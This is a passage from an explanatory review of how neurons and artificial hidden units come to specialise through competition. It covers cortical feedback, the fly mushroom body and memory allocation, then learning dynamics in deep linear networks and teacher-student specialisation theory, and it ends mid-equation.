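Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons in the cortex, receive much of their feedback from other areas through their apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the cortex. In 1999, Matthew Larkum and colleagues found that input to the apical dendrites of rat neurons had little effect by itself, but could turn a single spike into a burst if it arrived within a few milliseconds of the spike. This is roughly how feedback would have to work to strengthen active neurons without activating silent ones.

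*An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (Bennett, 2020) proposes that top-down feedback could pick the winners. Feedback to the apical dendrites brings some neurons closer to firing. When input arrives from below, those neurons fire and inhibit their neighbours before the neighbours can respond. Each step has some experimental support, but the full sequence is a theory.

Feedback can also work by disinhibition, described earlier, in which inhibitory neurons containing the molecule VIP silence other inhibitory neurons containing somatostatin (SST).

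Experiments on mice published in 2014 showed that the frontal cortex can use this route. Using light to activate neurons in the cingulate area strengthened responses in V1, and all five mice trained on a visual discrimination task performed better. Activating the cingulate axons at a single spot in V1 strengthened responses there and weakened them nearby. VIP cells were essential for the increase, while SST cells contributed to the decrease. One feedback pathway can therefore strengthen some neurons' responses while weakening others', as expected of a top-down bias on competition.

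But disinhibition is not always top-down. Running also activates VIP cells in mouse V1, mostly through input from the basal forebrain, a region beneath the cortex. When researchers destroyed these cells, running no longer strengthened visual responses.

Feedback from different frontal areas can have opposite effects. In *Distinct roles of prefrontal subregion feedback to the primary visual cortex*, Åhrlund-Richter, Osako and colleagues (2025) recorded from axons that reach mouse V1 from the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex. About 17% of the cingulate axons responded to striped patterns, compared with 6% of the orbitofrontal ones. They then compared the same V1 neurons with and without each kind of feedback. Cingulate feedback improved the neurons' encoding of visual stimuli, depending on how aroused the mouse was, whereas orbitofrontal feedback worsened their encoding of high-contrast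 stimuli.

Åhrlund-Richter and colleagues traced the connections and found that cingulate and orbitofrontal axons both contact excitatory neurons and several kinds of inhibitory neuron, including VIP and SST cells. This complicates the explanation suggested by earlier work, that cingulate axons recruit VIP cells and orbitofrontal axons recruit SST cells. They also warn that stimulating a pathway with light produces artificial patterns of activity, which may not match its normal activity. Their mice watched images and ran freely rather than performing a task, so the study shows how feedback varies with arousal and movement but not how it selects between objects.

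In *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, Aquino, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana (2026) looked for disinhibition in trained artificial networks. Each network had to report whether two stimuli matched or give the opposite answer, depending on a cue. Halving the strength of connections between inhibitory units severely disrupted performance, while weakening connections between excitatory units had little effect. In networks with separate sensory and higher modules, removing the connections between inhibitory units in the sensory module made the cue much harder to decode there.

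Aquino and colleagues then reanalysed recordings from mouse V1. The pattern inside a neuron's receptive field was the same in every trial, but it was sometimes part of a figure and sometimes part of the background. A classifier could distinguish the two cases from V1 activity, but did so less accurately when VIP cells were silenced. This is consistent with their model but is only modest evidence for it. They used a one-sided statistical test, and silencing VIP cells changes inhibition throughout V1, so the drop in accuracy could have causes other than the loss of a top-down signal.

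### Two thousand cells and one inhibitory neuron

The clearest case of competition through shared inhibition is in the fruit fly. Its brain processes smells in the mushroom body, which has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side. A typical odour activates only 5% to 10% of them. The Kenyon cells on each side excite a single large neuron called APL, which inhibits them in return. This wiring closely resembles the circuit with one inhibitory neuron described earlier, but the result is k-winners-take-all rather than a single winner.

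In 2014, Andrew Lin and colleagues blocked each half of this loop in turn. More Kenyon cells then responded to each odour, and the responses to different odours became more alike. Flies with a disrupted loop could still learn to tell very different odours apart, but not similar ones. This evidence is unusually complete because it connects the inhibition to the number of active cells and then to what the animal can learn.

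However, Hoger Amin and colleagues found in 2020 that APL's activity and inhibition are partly local, so a Kenyon cell may compete more strongly with some Kenyon cells than with others.

Winning also affects learning differently here than in competitive learning. The inputs to each Kenyon cell are close to random, and the best-understood learning happens at the cells' output connections. When a punishment follows an odour, dopamine weakens the connections from active Kenyon cells to output neurons that promote approach. The winners determine where the memory is stored, but they don't have to become more specialised themselves. The selection also happens within the layer. Learning can affect it, since APL responds less to an odour after the fly has learned about it, but this isn't the same as a later layer selecting which Kenyon cells win.

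### Which neurons store a memory

In the mouse amygdala, competition seems to determine which neurons store a memory. When a mouse learns that a tone predicts a shock, about 70% of the main neurons in the lateral amygdala receive the necessary input, but only about a quarter change as a result.

In 2007, Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues investigated what distinguishes the neurons that are recruited into a memory. They used a virus to raise the level of CREB, a protein involved in memory, in a random minority of neurons in mice. These neurons were several times more likely than their neighbours to be active when the mice later recalled the memory. The total number of active neurons stayed about the same, so the neurons with extra CREB had displaced others. In 2009, the same group killed the neurons with extra CREB after training, and the mice lost the memory. Killing a similar number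 of neurons at random did not erase it.

CREB makes neurons more excitable, and later experiments showed that excitability alone is enough to give them an advantage in joining a memory. In 2014, Adelaide Yiu and colleagues made a random set of amygdala neurons more excitable shortly before training, and those neurons were more likely to become part of the memory. The advantage can last for hours. Asim Rashid and colleagues found in 2016 that two fearful events six hours apart recruited overlapping sets of neurons, while events a day apart recruited largely separate ones.

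These experiments altered the neurons artificially, but natural differences seem to matter too. In a 2024 study of the mouse hippocampus, Andrew Mocle and colleagues found that neurons recruited to a memory had been more active than others three hours before training, but not a day before. Inhibiting neurons that had been active three hours before training disrupted the memory.

This resembles the head start that lets one hidden unit win over another, but it isn't evidence of top-down selection, because either the experimenters chose the neurons or the neurons happened to be more excitable at the time. A signal from elsewhere in the brain can influence how strongly a memory forms. In 2019, András Szőnyi and colleagues described brainstem neurons in mice that inhibit SST cells in the hippocampus, and showed that silencing or stimulating these brainstem neurons could strengthen or weaken a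 memory of a frightening place. The brainstem neurons therefore act as a kind of plasticity gate, but they didn't show that the gate selects particular neurons according to what they represent.

### Learning what matters to the task

If feedback guides learning in the cortex, people and animals should learn more about the features they attend to. Merav Ahissar and Shaul Hochstein tested this in 1993 by training people on two tasks that used the same images. In one task, people spotted an odd element in an array of lines, and in the other they judged the shape of the whole array. Practice on one task gave little benefit on the other, so seeing the images was not enough to learn both tasks.

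However, people can learn about a stimulus without attending to it. In 2001, Takeo Watanabe and colleagues had participants identify letters while background dots drifted in one direction, too weakly for anyone to notice. The participants later became better at detecting that direction. In 2003, Aaron Seitz and Watanabe showed several directions equally often but paired only one with the target letters. Participants improved only at detecting that direction. A signal broadcast whenever a target appears could explain this result without any feedback directed at motion-sensitive neurons.

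Recordings from monkeys give mixed evidence. Aniek Schoups and colleagues reported in 2001 that monkeys trained to judge the angle of a striped pattern had V1 neurons that were more sensitive to small changes around the trained angle. The change was confined to neurons well suited to signalling such differences, which is what a precise teaching signal would produce. But when Geoffrey Ghose and colleagues trained monkeys on a similar task, they found little change in V1 or V2.

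The effects of attention on V1 are also small. In 2010, Elizabeth Buffalo and colleagues compared V1, V2 and V4 in monkeys and found that attention had its largest and earliest effects in V4 and its smallest and latest in V1. This order fits a signal that travels backwards through the visual areas. But if feedback barely changes which V1 neurons fire most, it can't do much to train them by changing the winners, a limitation that a plasticity gate would not have.

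Some apparent changes in V1 may not be stored there. In 2004, Wu Li and colleagues found that V1 neurons in trained monkeys responded differently to the same image depending on which of two tasks the animal was performing. In 2015, Hiroshi Makino and Takaki Komiyama followed V1 in mice over several days as the animals learned that a pattern predicted an event. Input from the retrosplenial cortex, a higher area, grew stronger, and V1 responses changed. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex partly reversed the change in V1 responses, so at least some of that change depended on ongoing feedback rather than on new weights in the V1 neurons themselves.

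### Does feedback choose which neurons change?

Better evidence for a plasticity gate comes from the part of the mouse cortex that responds to the whiskers. Repeatedly moving a whisker can strengthen connections onto pyramidal cells there. Leena Williams and Anthony Holtmaat reported in 2019 that this strengthening depends on input from a higher-order region of the thalamus, which acts through VIP cells. This is the same disinhibitory route as in V1, but here it controls whether connections change.

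Guy Doron and colleagues (2020) linked such a signal to behaviour. They trained rodents to report a weak electrical stimulus applied directly to the whisker cortex. Learning required input from the perirhinal cortex, which connects the cortex to the hippocampus. This input arrives mainly at the apical dendrites of pyramidal cells. As the animals learned, some of these cells developed distinct responses to the stimulus, often in bursts. Disrupting activity in the dendrites impaired learning. The experiment shows that some neurons need feedback to acquire a new response, but it doesn't show that feedback determines which neurons acquire one.

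To show that, experimenters have to know what each neuron contributes to the task. For a 2023 preprint, Valerio Francioni and colleagues set those contributions themselves by connecting a few neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex to a display. Activity in one group of four or five neurons turned a striped pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in another group turned it away. The researchers compared activity in each neuron's apical dendrites with that in its cell body. The difference carried information about reward and error, and its sign depended on which group the neuron was in. The difference also predicted how the neuron's activity would change with learning.

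This is the closest match so far to the separate signal that backpropagation sends to each hidden unit, since a broadcast reward signal would be the same for both groups. But the main finding is a correlation, and it concerns changes in neurons' activity rather than the features they came to represent. No experiment has yet directed feedback to chosen cortical neurons during learning and shown that this made them specialise while equally suitable neighbours did not.

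### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many cortical neurons don't specialise in the sense used for hidden units. A neuron in the prefrontal cortex may respond to one object during one task and a different object during another, a property called mixed selectivity.

Mixed responses can be more useful than specialised ones. Suppose an animal should press a lever for object A in task 1 and for object B in task 2, but not for the other two combinations. One neuron responds to A, another responds to task 1, and an output neuron adds up their weighted responses and a bias. Whatever the weights, the outputs for the two "press" combinations have the same total as the outputs for the two "don't press" combinations, so the output neuron can't be above a threshold for both of the first pair and below it for both of the second. Adding a neuron that responds only to A in task 1 solves the problem.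 With weights of −1, −1 and 2 and a bias of 1, the output is 1 when the animal should press and 0 when it shouldn't.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found mixed responses in 237 prefrontal neurons recorded while monkeys remembered sequences of objects. These responses let a simple readout make many more distinctions, but the number of distinctions fell sharply when the monkeys made mistakes. This links mixed selectivity to correct performance, although it doesn't prove that one causes the other.

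Mixed selectivity also occurs outside the prefrontal cortex. In a preprint first posted in 2024, Lorenzo Posani and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 neurons from 43 areas of the mouse cortex during a decision task. They looked within each area for distinct groups of neurons with similar responses, which would be expected if different neurons specialised in different features. Such groups were rare and limited to primary sensory areas. A competitive model in which each unit ends up with one class or cluster is therefore a poor description of most of the cortex. The result doesn't rule out competition, since neurons can also compete to represent combinations of features.

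## Does ordinary backpropagation make hidden units compete?

Hidden units in a plain feedforward network can compete through the residual error they share, even though the network has no inhibition between them and no feedback activity.

### Two pathways and one target

The smallest example has two parallel pathways from one input to one output. Each pathway is a chain of weights with no nonlinearity, and its strength a is the product of those weights. The network multiplies its input by a₁ + a₂. The correct multiplier is s = 1, so the residual error is proportional to s − a₁ − a₂.

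Suppose each pathway has L layers and starts out balanced, with the same weight w in every layer, so that a = w^L. Backpropagation changes each weight by the residual times the product of the pathway's other weights, which is w^(L − 1). Changing one weight then changes a by w^(L − 1) times as much. Adding this up over the L layers gives, for each pathway,

da/dt = L · a^(2 − 2/L) · (s − a₁ − a₂)

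Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the single-pathway version in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). The equation treats training as continuous, which is accurate when the learning rate is small.

With two layers, the equation becomes da/dt = 2a(s − a₁ − a₂). Both pathways grow at the same percentage rate, so if they start at 0.01 and 0.001, they stay at ten to one and end near 0.91 and 0.09. With three layers, the equation becomes da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a₁ − a₂), and the same start leads to about 0.996 and 0.004. The last column of the table shows what happens when the first pathway has only a small head start.

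| Layers in each pathway | Final strengths from 0.01 and 0.001 | Final strengths from 0.010 and 0.009 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 and 0.004 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.81 and 0.19 |

The losing pathway would grow from 0.001 to 1 if trained alone, but it stays small because the other pathway removes the residual first.

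Depth increases the competition between pathways because a pathway's weights control how fast it learns. With one layer, both pathways grow by the same amount, so a head start makes almost no difference. With two layers, they grow by the same percentage. With three or more, the stronger pathway grows by a larger percentage. In the three-layer example, the pathway that starts at 0.01 initially grows 2.15 times as fast, in percentage terms, as the one that starts at 0.001. Its larger weights pass more of the error to each layer and increase the effect of each weight change on the output.

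In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit is a two-layer pathway made up of its incoming weights and its output weight. Two units that have learned the same feature should therefore tend to share it in proportion to their starting strengths. One unit can take over almost all of the feature from an equally suitable unit only if the network is deeper or their starting strengths are very unequal.

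Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, tested the effect of depth in larger networks, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Their task contained several independent features. With two layers of weights, the two pathways divided each feature roughly equally. With three or four layers, the division was lopsided, and with seven, each of the strongest features was mostly in one pathway. Which pathway got which feature depended on the random starting weights. Networks with ReLU or S-shaped tanh units followed the same trend.

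The two-layer pathways in these simulations shared features evenly because wide pathways start out almost equally strong. Shi and colleagues show that infinitely wide pathways start exactly equal and share every feature at any depth. Competition therefore depends on small random differences in initial strength, which depth amplifies.

An early setback can also influence the competition. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), temporarily impairing one pathway early in training let the other learn more of the feature, and the effect grew stronger as depth increased from 2 to 13. In the two-unit network that Jarvis and colleagues studied, an imbalance between incoming and output weights gives one unit a head start. As that unit reduces the error, the time at which the slower unit would begin learning keeps moving later.

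### Large training steps can undo a win

These results assume a small learning rate. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that larger steps can undo the winning units' advantage.

Their argument uses sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around a solution. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness. Otherwise each step overshoots and training bounces around. For two balanced pathways that fit the target, the sharpness is

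L · (a₁^(2 − 2/L) + a₂^(2 − 2/L))

With three layers and a target of 1, the maximum curvature of the loss is 3 if one pathway produces the whole output and 2.38 if two pathways share it equally. The winner-take-all solution is therefore stable only for learning rates below 0.67, while the even split is stable up to 0.84.

At learning rates between those two values, one pathway wins at first, as before, because the sharpness is low while both strengths are small. Then, as the winner approaches the target, the sharpness passes the limit and the output starts to swing above and below the target. Each pair of swings moves some strength from the winner to the loser, until the solution is flat enough to be stable. By the formula, a learning rate of 0.7 would leave the winner at about 0.95 and the loser at about 0.05, and a rate of 0.8 would leave them at about 0.73 and 0.27.

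Kim and Lee saw the same two stages in a small tanh network with two three-layer pathways. Large steps are common in practice, so theories that assume tiny steps may exaggerate how completely one pathway wins in a deep network. This caveat doesn't apply to two-layer pathways, where the sharpness is the same however they divide the target.

### Features can crowd one another out

The shared residual can also stop a network from learning a second feature, even when it has plenty of units to spare. Classifiers usually train with a loss called cross-entropy, which sends back the difference between 1 and the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, this difference is

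1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the correct class's lead over the other one before softmax. The signal is 0.5 when the classes are level and 0.007 when the lead is 5. If one feature is enough to classify an image confidently, that image teaches the network almost nothing about its other features.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph. The network then relied only on brightness to tell them apart.

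*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a ReLU network with 500 hidden units trained to classify points on a plane. In one arrangement, the network needed both coordinates to separate the classes and used both. Shifting the points slightly made the horizontal coordinate sufficient, and the network then ignored the vertical one. The features compete in this example, but the units may not, because hundreds of them can all respond to the winning feature.

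### Copying a network whose units are known

With real data, nobody knows in advance which features the hidden units should learn. In the teacher–student setting, a student network learns to copy a fixed teacher network, so researchers can compare each student unit with each teacher unit. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) describes the setting as a convenient way to generate structured tasks that are still simple enough to analyse. If the student has more hidden units than the teacher, it is over-parameterised, and some of its units have no teacher unit to copy.

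The student sees only the teacher's final outputs, never its hidden units. Tian and colleagues asked how a hidden student unit could come to match a hidden teacher unit all the same. They answer with what they call the recursive gradient rule. If unit j is on, the backpropagated gradient it receives is

(sum over teacher units t of β*ⱼₜ · hₜ) − (sum over student units k of βⱼₖ · hₖ)

and if it is off, the gradient is zero. Each h is a unit's response. The first sum pulls the unit towards the teacher units that are active, and the second pushes it away from whatever the student already supplies. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, β*ⱼₜ is the output weight of unit j times that of teacher unit t, and βⱼₖ is the same product for two student units.

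Suppose a teacher unit T responds with 2 and has an output weight of 1. Student unit A responds with 1.5 and has an output weight of 0.8, and student unit B responds with 1 and has an output weight of 0.2.

| Student unit | Pull from T | Push from A | Push from B | Gradient received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The student's output is 1.4 and the residual is 0.6. Multiplying the residual by each output weight gives the same two gradients, so the rule is ordinary backpropagation with its terms rearranged. The rearrangement makes the competition visible, because if A's response rose to 2.25, the push on B would exactly cancel the pull and B would stop learning.

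When a network has several outputs, each unit has several output weights, and each β compares one unit's full set with another's. Suppose a student unit affects only the first output and a teacher unit affects only the second. The teacher unit then exerts no pull on the student unit, even if both respond to the same inputs. Top-down modulation, as Tian and colleagues use the term, can therefore determine which teacher units attract a student unit.

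In deeper networks, each layer's β values follow from those of the layer above, starting at the output, and they change with the input. The rule holds exactly at any depth for ReLU networks trained on squared error, but it gives only the direction of a single training step. Tian and colleagues needed further assumptions to determine where training ends up.

### Units that start near a teacher unit

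Their Theorem 4 covers one layer with equal numbers of student and teacher units. Theorem 5 covers a network with one hidden layer and more student units than teacher units.

| Assumption about | Theorem 4 | Theorem 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Each student unit starts near its own teacher unit | One student unit starts near each teacher unit; the others are spare |
| Overlap | Two teacher units are rarely active together | The same, and the spare units rarely overlap with teacher units or with each other |
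| Signal from above | Equal for every pair of units | Set by output weights, which also learn |
| Inputs to the layer | Uncorrelated, with equal variance | The same |

Three more assumptions apply to both. The length of each unit's incoming weight vector stays the same during training. Small changes to a unit's weights change its overlap with other units only slightly. The theorems also treat the signal from above, the units' on–off states and the responses below as if they varied independently, and so replace the average of their product with the product of their averages.

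Let θ₀ be the largest starting angle between a student unit and its teacher unit, and m the number of teacher units. The overlap ε is the largest share of one teacher unit's active inputs that also activate another. Theorem 4 says that every student unit converges to its teacher unit if

cos θ₀ − (m − 1) · ε · M > 0

where M is a constant of at least 1 that grows with the starting angle. The left-hand side also sets the guaranteed speed. A closer start or less overlap makes convergence faster.

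Tian and colleagues expect a student unit to speed up as it approaches a teacher unit, and describe it as snapping to the teacher. The pull towards the teacher is proportional to the share of inputs that activate both units. For ReLU units without biases and normally distributed inputs, that share is 25% when the units' weights are at right angles and 50% when they line up. A student that is already close is therefore pulled more strongly than one further away, much as a strong pathway grows faster than a weak one.

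The paper calls this winner-take-all, but its theorem assumes that every student unit begins next to a different teacher unit, so no unit loses. The theorem shows that a head start speeds up learning, and it does not cover units that start badly.

### How output weights mute the spare units

Theorem 5 also covers the losing units, the spare ones whose output weights shrink to zero. Units that start near teacher units converge to them, along with their output weights, if the initial errors in those weights are not too large.

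By assumption, a spare unit rarely responds to the same inputs as a teacher unit. When the spare unit responds, the correct output is therefore usually close to zero, so its contribution is mostly error. Each training step reduces its output weight by a fraction roughly equal to the learning rate times the unit's mean squared response. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the mean squared response is 0.5, the weight falls by 5% a step, from 1 to about 0.08 in 50 steps.

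As the spare unit's output weight shrinks, so does the signal to its incoming weights, which soon stop changing and stay near their starting values. The unit also affects the others less, so they can converge faster. The analysis by Tian and colleagues does not require the spare unit to find a feature or fall silent, and it can keep responding to its inputs after the network has stopped using it.

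They conclude that an engineer pruning a trained network, or removing its unneeded units, could check how strongly the layers above depend on a unit instead of checking the size of its incoming weights. They also suggest that the theorem may explain lottery tickets, small subnetworks that train well from their original starting weights.

The theorem doesn't cover two student units that start near the same teacher unit. Tian and colleagues expect both to move towards it until together they fully account for it, but they leave the proof for later. The two-pathway example suggests that neither should eliminate the other, because once both point in the teacher unit's direction, they behave like two pathways with two layers each. In a network with one hidden layer, then, the muted units are the ones that match no teacher unit, and a unit that is only the second-best match may well continue to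 account for part of a teacher unit.

### Tests with random and trained teachers

Tian and colleagues first checked Theorem 5 with a teacher that had 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and 30 outputs, and students with two, five or ten times as many hidden units. They placed 20 of the student's units at varying distances from the teacher units and repeated each experiment 32 times. When those units started close, their output weights soon separated clearly from those of the spare units, even if all the output weights started out similar. When they started far away but with accurate output weights, a gap between the two groups existed from the beginning but did not widen.

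The main experiments used deeper networks with random initial weights. One teacher had four hidden layers of 50, 75, 100 and 125 units, and another was convolutional. Each student had ten times as many units or channels in every layer as its teacher. The researchers found the best-matching student unit for each teacher unit and tracked how closely their responses correlated.

With random teachers and unlimited random inputs, the correlations rose throughout training, coming close to 1 in the lowest layer but staying smaller in the layers above. The eventual winners already ranked high among the candidates early on, especially after the first pass through the data, so the random starting weights alone did not fully determine which units won. After training, the student units that matched a teacher unit most closely also had the strongest top-down connection to it, as the theory predicts.

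Changing the set-up one part at a time gave a more mixed picture:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Smaller teacher (10, 15, 20 and 25 units) | Much faster matching |
| Ten times as many student units, instead of equal numbers | Steadier training and closer matches |
| 20 or 50 times as many | Slower matching |
| A fixed set of inputs instead of unlimited new ones | Matching stalled after a few passes |

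Extra student units give each teacher unit more nearby candidates, but too many also hinder learning. Tian and colleagues explain that, with a fixed dataset, some units are active for very few examples and so have little to learn from.

They suspect the same problem in their experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the units did not follow the pattern seen with random inputs. The two teachers classified 54.95% and 86.4% of images correctly, and the students often did about one percentage point better. A student can therefore learn its teacher's task without closely copying the teacher's hidden units, which limits what the unit-matching theory explains about real images.

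### How demanding are the assumptions?

Theorem 4's condition limits how often units can be active together. With ten teacher units and a starting angle of 60 degrees, the overlap must be below about 5%, even with the smallest possible M. ReLU units without biases overlap far more. If their weights are at right angles and the inputs are normally distributed, each unit shares half of its active inputs with any other. To get below 5%, each unit would have to be active on less than about 5% of inputs. The limit is even lower with more teacher units.

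Tian and colleagues looked for signs of small overlap in four VGG networks, standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet. These networks use BatchNorm, which rescales each unit's input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and bias. A negative bias makes a unit respond less often. Most of the biases were negative, particularly in the upper layers.

This supports the direction of the assumption more than its size. If the inputs were normally distributed, a bias of −0.5 times the scale would leave a unit on for about 31% of them, and reducing that to 5% would take a bias of about −1.64 times the scale. Counting negative biases also doesn't measure how often two units respond together.

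However, the theorem's condition is sufficient and may not be necessary. In the experiments with random teachers, the biases were at most 0.5 in size while the inputs had a standard deviation of 10, so the units in the first hidden layer must have been on about half the time. Their overlap was far from small, yet that layer produced the best matches, so small overlap is probably more a requirement of the proof than of the network.

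Some student units may come to match teacher units because they happen to start close to them, but such starts become rarer as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs, as in the fully connected random-teacher experiments, about 1% of randomly chosen weight vectors lie within 60 degrees of a given teacher unit. A first layer of 500 student units would therefore contain about five that start this close to each teacher unit. With 100 inputs, the chance is roughly one in 20 million. Adding more units can't make up for that, so something other than a lucky starting direction must bring units close in high dimensions. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) builds partly on the finding that nearby students converge faster, and examines which kinds of teacher a student can learn at all.

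For networks with more than one hidden layer, Tian and colleagues offer only a conjecture. In each layer, some units would start near teacher units and converge to them. A spare unit's connections to these successful units in the next layer would shrink to zero, as in Theorem 5. Its connections to other spare units could take any value, but those units would be disconnected in a higher layer, since the output layer has no spare units. The experimental results fit this conjecture best in the lowest layers.

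### What a fully trained student must look like

Tian (2019), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, assumes that training has succeeded and works out what the student must then contain, rather than following the units through training. This approach doesn't need to assume small overlap or a lucky start.

The argument relies on the kink in ReLU. Suppose the input is a single number x and the teacher is one unit, max(0, x − 1), whose output bends at x = 1. Student units that bend at 0.9 and 1.1 can approximate the teacher closely, but some error remains around 1, and any active student unit with a nonzero output weight still receives a gradient from it. So if the gradient is zero for every input in that region, some student unit must bend at exactly x = 1. With more inputs, the kink becomes a boundary between the inputs that turn a unit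 on and those that leave it off, and the same reasoning applies.

Tian proves that each teacher unit then has at least one student unit with the same boundary. This holds when the teacher units have different boundaries, the data surround those boundaries, and some student unit that the teacher unit can influence is active there. By the same reasoning, a losing student unit, whose boundary no teacher unit shares, must have an output weight of zero because nothing cancels its kink. The exception is a group of student units with the same boundary, whose contributions can cancel one another.

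This argument does not apply to linear networks, because they have no kinks. Many different combinations of linear units can produce the same output, so the units need not match individual teacher units.

In practice, gradients never reach exactly zero and data are finite. Tian shows that, for one hidden layer, small gradients and a moderate number of examples are enough for approximate matches if the training set also includes slightly shifted copies of the examples. For deeper networks, the theorem covers only the lowest layer, and the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth.

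The condition also depends on output weights. A teacher unit with a larger effect on the output needs less complete training before the theorem guarantees a match. Tian tested this with 20 teacher units whose output weights ranged from strong to weak. The students matched the strong units quickly but left the weak ones unmatched for a long time. Student networks with as many units as the teacher got stuck, although that was enough to copy it perfectly. In networks with four hidden layers, matching occurred in every layer, including the ones the theorem doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10, wider students matched a pruned teacher more closely and classified more images correctly.

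These results give strong reason to think that spare units lose their influence in a well-trained student. They don't predict which unit wins, since any student unit could end up with the right boundary, and they don't guarantee that training will produce such a student.

### Starting from small random weights

Proofs from 2026 follow training from small random weights, without a lucky start, but only for very simple targets.

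*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies two student units learning from two teacher units. Both students first turn towards the direction halfway between the two teacher units, rather than towards the nearest one, and only later separate and specialise. The first stage makes sense because the students share a residual. While their weights are tiny, their combined output is close to zero, so the residual is almost the whole target and pulls both units in nearly the same way. Once they have learned what the teacher units have in common, the remaining error can pull them apart. In this setting, a good starting direction does not give a unit the immediate advantage that "Luck Matters" describes.

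Two other papers also train the output weights, but with a target that is a linear function of the input. A ReLU network needs at least two units for this, one for the positive half and one for the negative half, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that a network with two hidden units can learn such a target from a finite number of examples. The units quickly line up with the right direction, and the remaining error then shrinks exponentially. With only two units, training from a random start always has some chance of failing.

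*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) covers networks with more hidden units than are needed to represent the target. A unit turns towards the target's direction if its output weight starts positive and the opposite way if it starts negative, so the initial sign determines which half of the target the unit learns. This is top-down modulation in Tian's sense, because the weight above a unit selects its feature before the unit has learned anything. But many units can learn the same half, so this case doesn't require a single winner. None of the three papers combines spare units with several distinct teacher units, which is the case Theorem 5 was meant to explain.

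## What decides which unit learns which feature?

Hidden units usually start with small random weights, so no unit has a feature of its own at first. Which unit learns which feature depends on small differences in those starting weights, on the structure of the data, and sometimes on what the other units have already learned.

### Breaking the symmetry

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla followed a student network with three hidden units as it learned to copy a teacher network with three. The units had an S-shaped (sigmoidal) response, all output weights were fixed at 1, and the teacher units' weight vectors were at right angles to one another.

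At first, the student units all learned the same direction, about 55 degrees from each of the three teacher units, and the error stopped falling. But this plateau is unstable. If a student unit overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit than with the others, the excess grows exponentially while its overlap with the other two shrinks. Each student unit eventually matched a different teacher unit, and the error fell to zero.

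Swapping two student units leaves the output unchanged, so no pairing of student and teacher units suits the task better than another. The starting weights therefore determine which student unit learns to match which teacher unit. They also affect how long the plateau lasts, because a smaller initial difference takes longer to grow. At a learning rate of 0.1, making the initial differences ten times smaller would lengthen the plateau by about 500 training examples for each input to the network, according to Saad and Solla's formula.

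Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that the plateau lasts longer when the teacher units resemble one another. If the learning rate is very low, the plateau disappears under natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the output.

With a fixed training set, the units may not specialise. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* shows that two student units have identical overlaps until the training set reaches a critical size. Above that size, specialisation grows with the square root of the excess, so it rises steeply at first.

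These studies keep the output weights fixed, as does *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), which leaves trainable ones to future work. Fixing the weights makes the mathematics easier, but a network then can't silence a spare unit by shrinking its output weight.

### Does the activation function decide?

In one experiment in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained a student with five hidden units to match a teacher with two, again with output weights fixed at 1. The student specialised with sigmoidal units, but with ReLU units every student unit kept some overlap with the teacher units.

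The spare sigmoidal units were not harmless. Goldt and colleagues added noise to the teacher's outputs, and the spare units picked it up. For M teacher units and L spare student units, the final error at a small learning rate is proportional to

L + M/√3

so each spare unit adds more error than a unit that has found its teacher. With two teacher units, going from no spare units to three raises this number from 1.15 to 4.15.

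When Goldt and colleagues also trained the output weights, the error of sigmoidal networks stayed the same or fell as the student network grew. They suggest that the network was in effect averaging several models, which it could do if several student units shared one teacher unit. In that case, a group of units sharing a feature would be better than a single winner.

The difference in specialisation between sigmoidal and ReLU networks may be due to their activation functions or to their starting weights, which also differed. The standard deviation of the starting weights was 1 in the sigmoidal networks and, with 784 inputs, about 0.19 in the ReLU networks.

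Jarvis and colleagues (2025) argue that the starting weights matter more than the activation function. They chose starting weights that made a ReLU student specialise and others that kept a sigmoidal student from specialising, the reverse of the 2019 result. The activation function therefore can't be the sole cause. It could still have an influence under ordinary starting weights, since Jarvis and colleagues picked theirs to make the point and also let the output weights learn.

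### A head start that training preserves

To find out which starting weights matter, Jarvis and colleagues analysed the network with two hidden units and no nonlinearity mentioned earlier. For a unit with output weight h and incoming weights w, the imbalance is

λ = h² − ‖w‖²

Gradient descent with a small learning rate leaves λ unchanged. With a single input, h changes at a rate of w times the residual error, and w changes at a rate of h times the residual error. Both h² and w² therefore change at a rate of 2hw times the residual error, so the difference between them stays constant and any initial imbalance lasts throughout training.

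The imbalance also sets a pathway's speed. For inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the pathway learns at a rate of

k = √(4s² + λ²)

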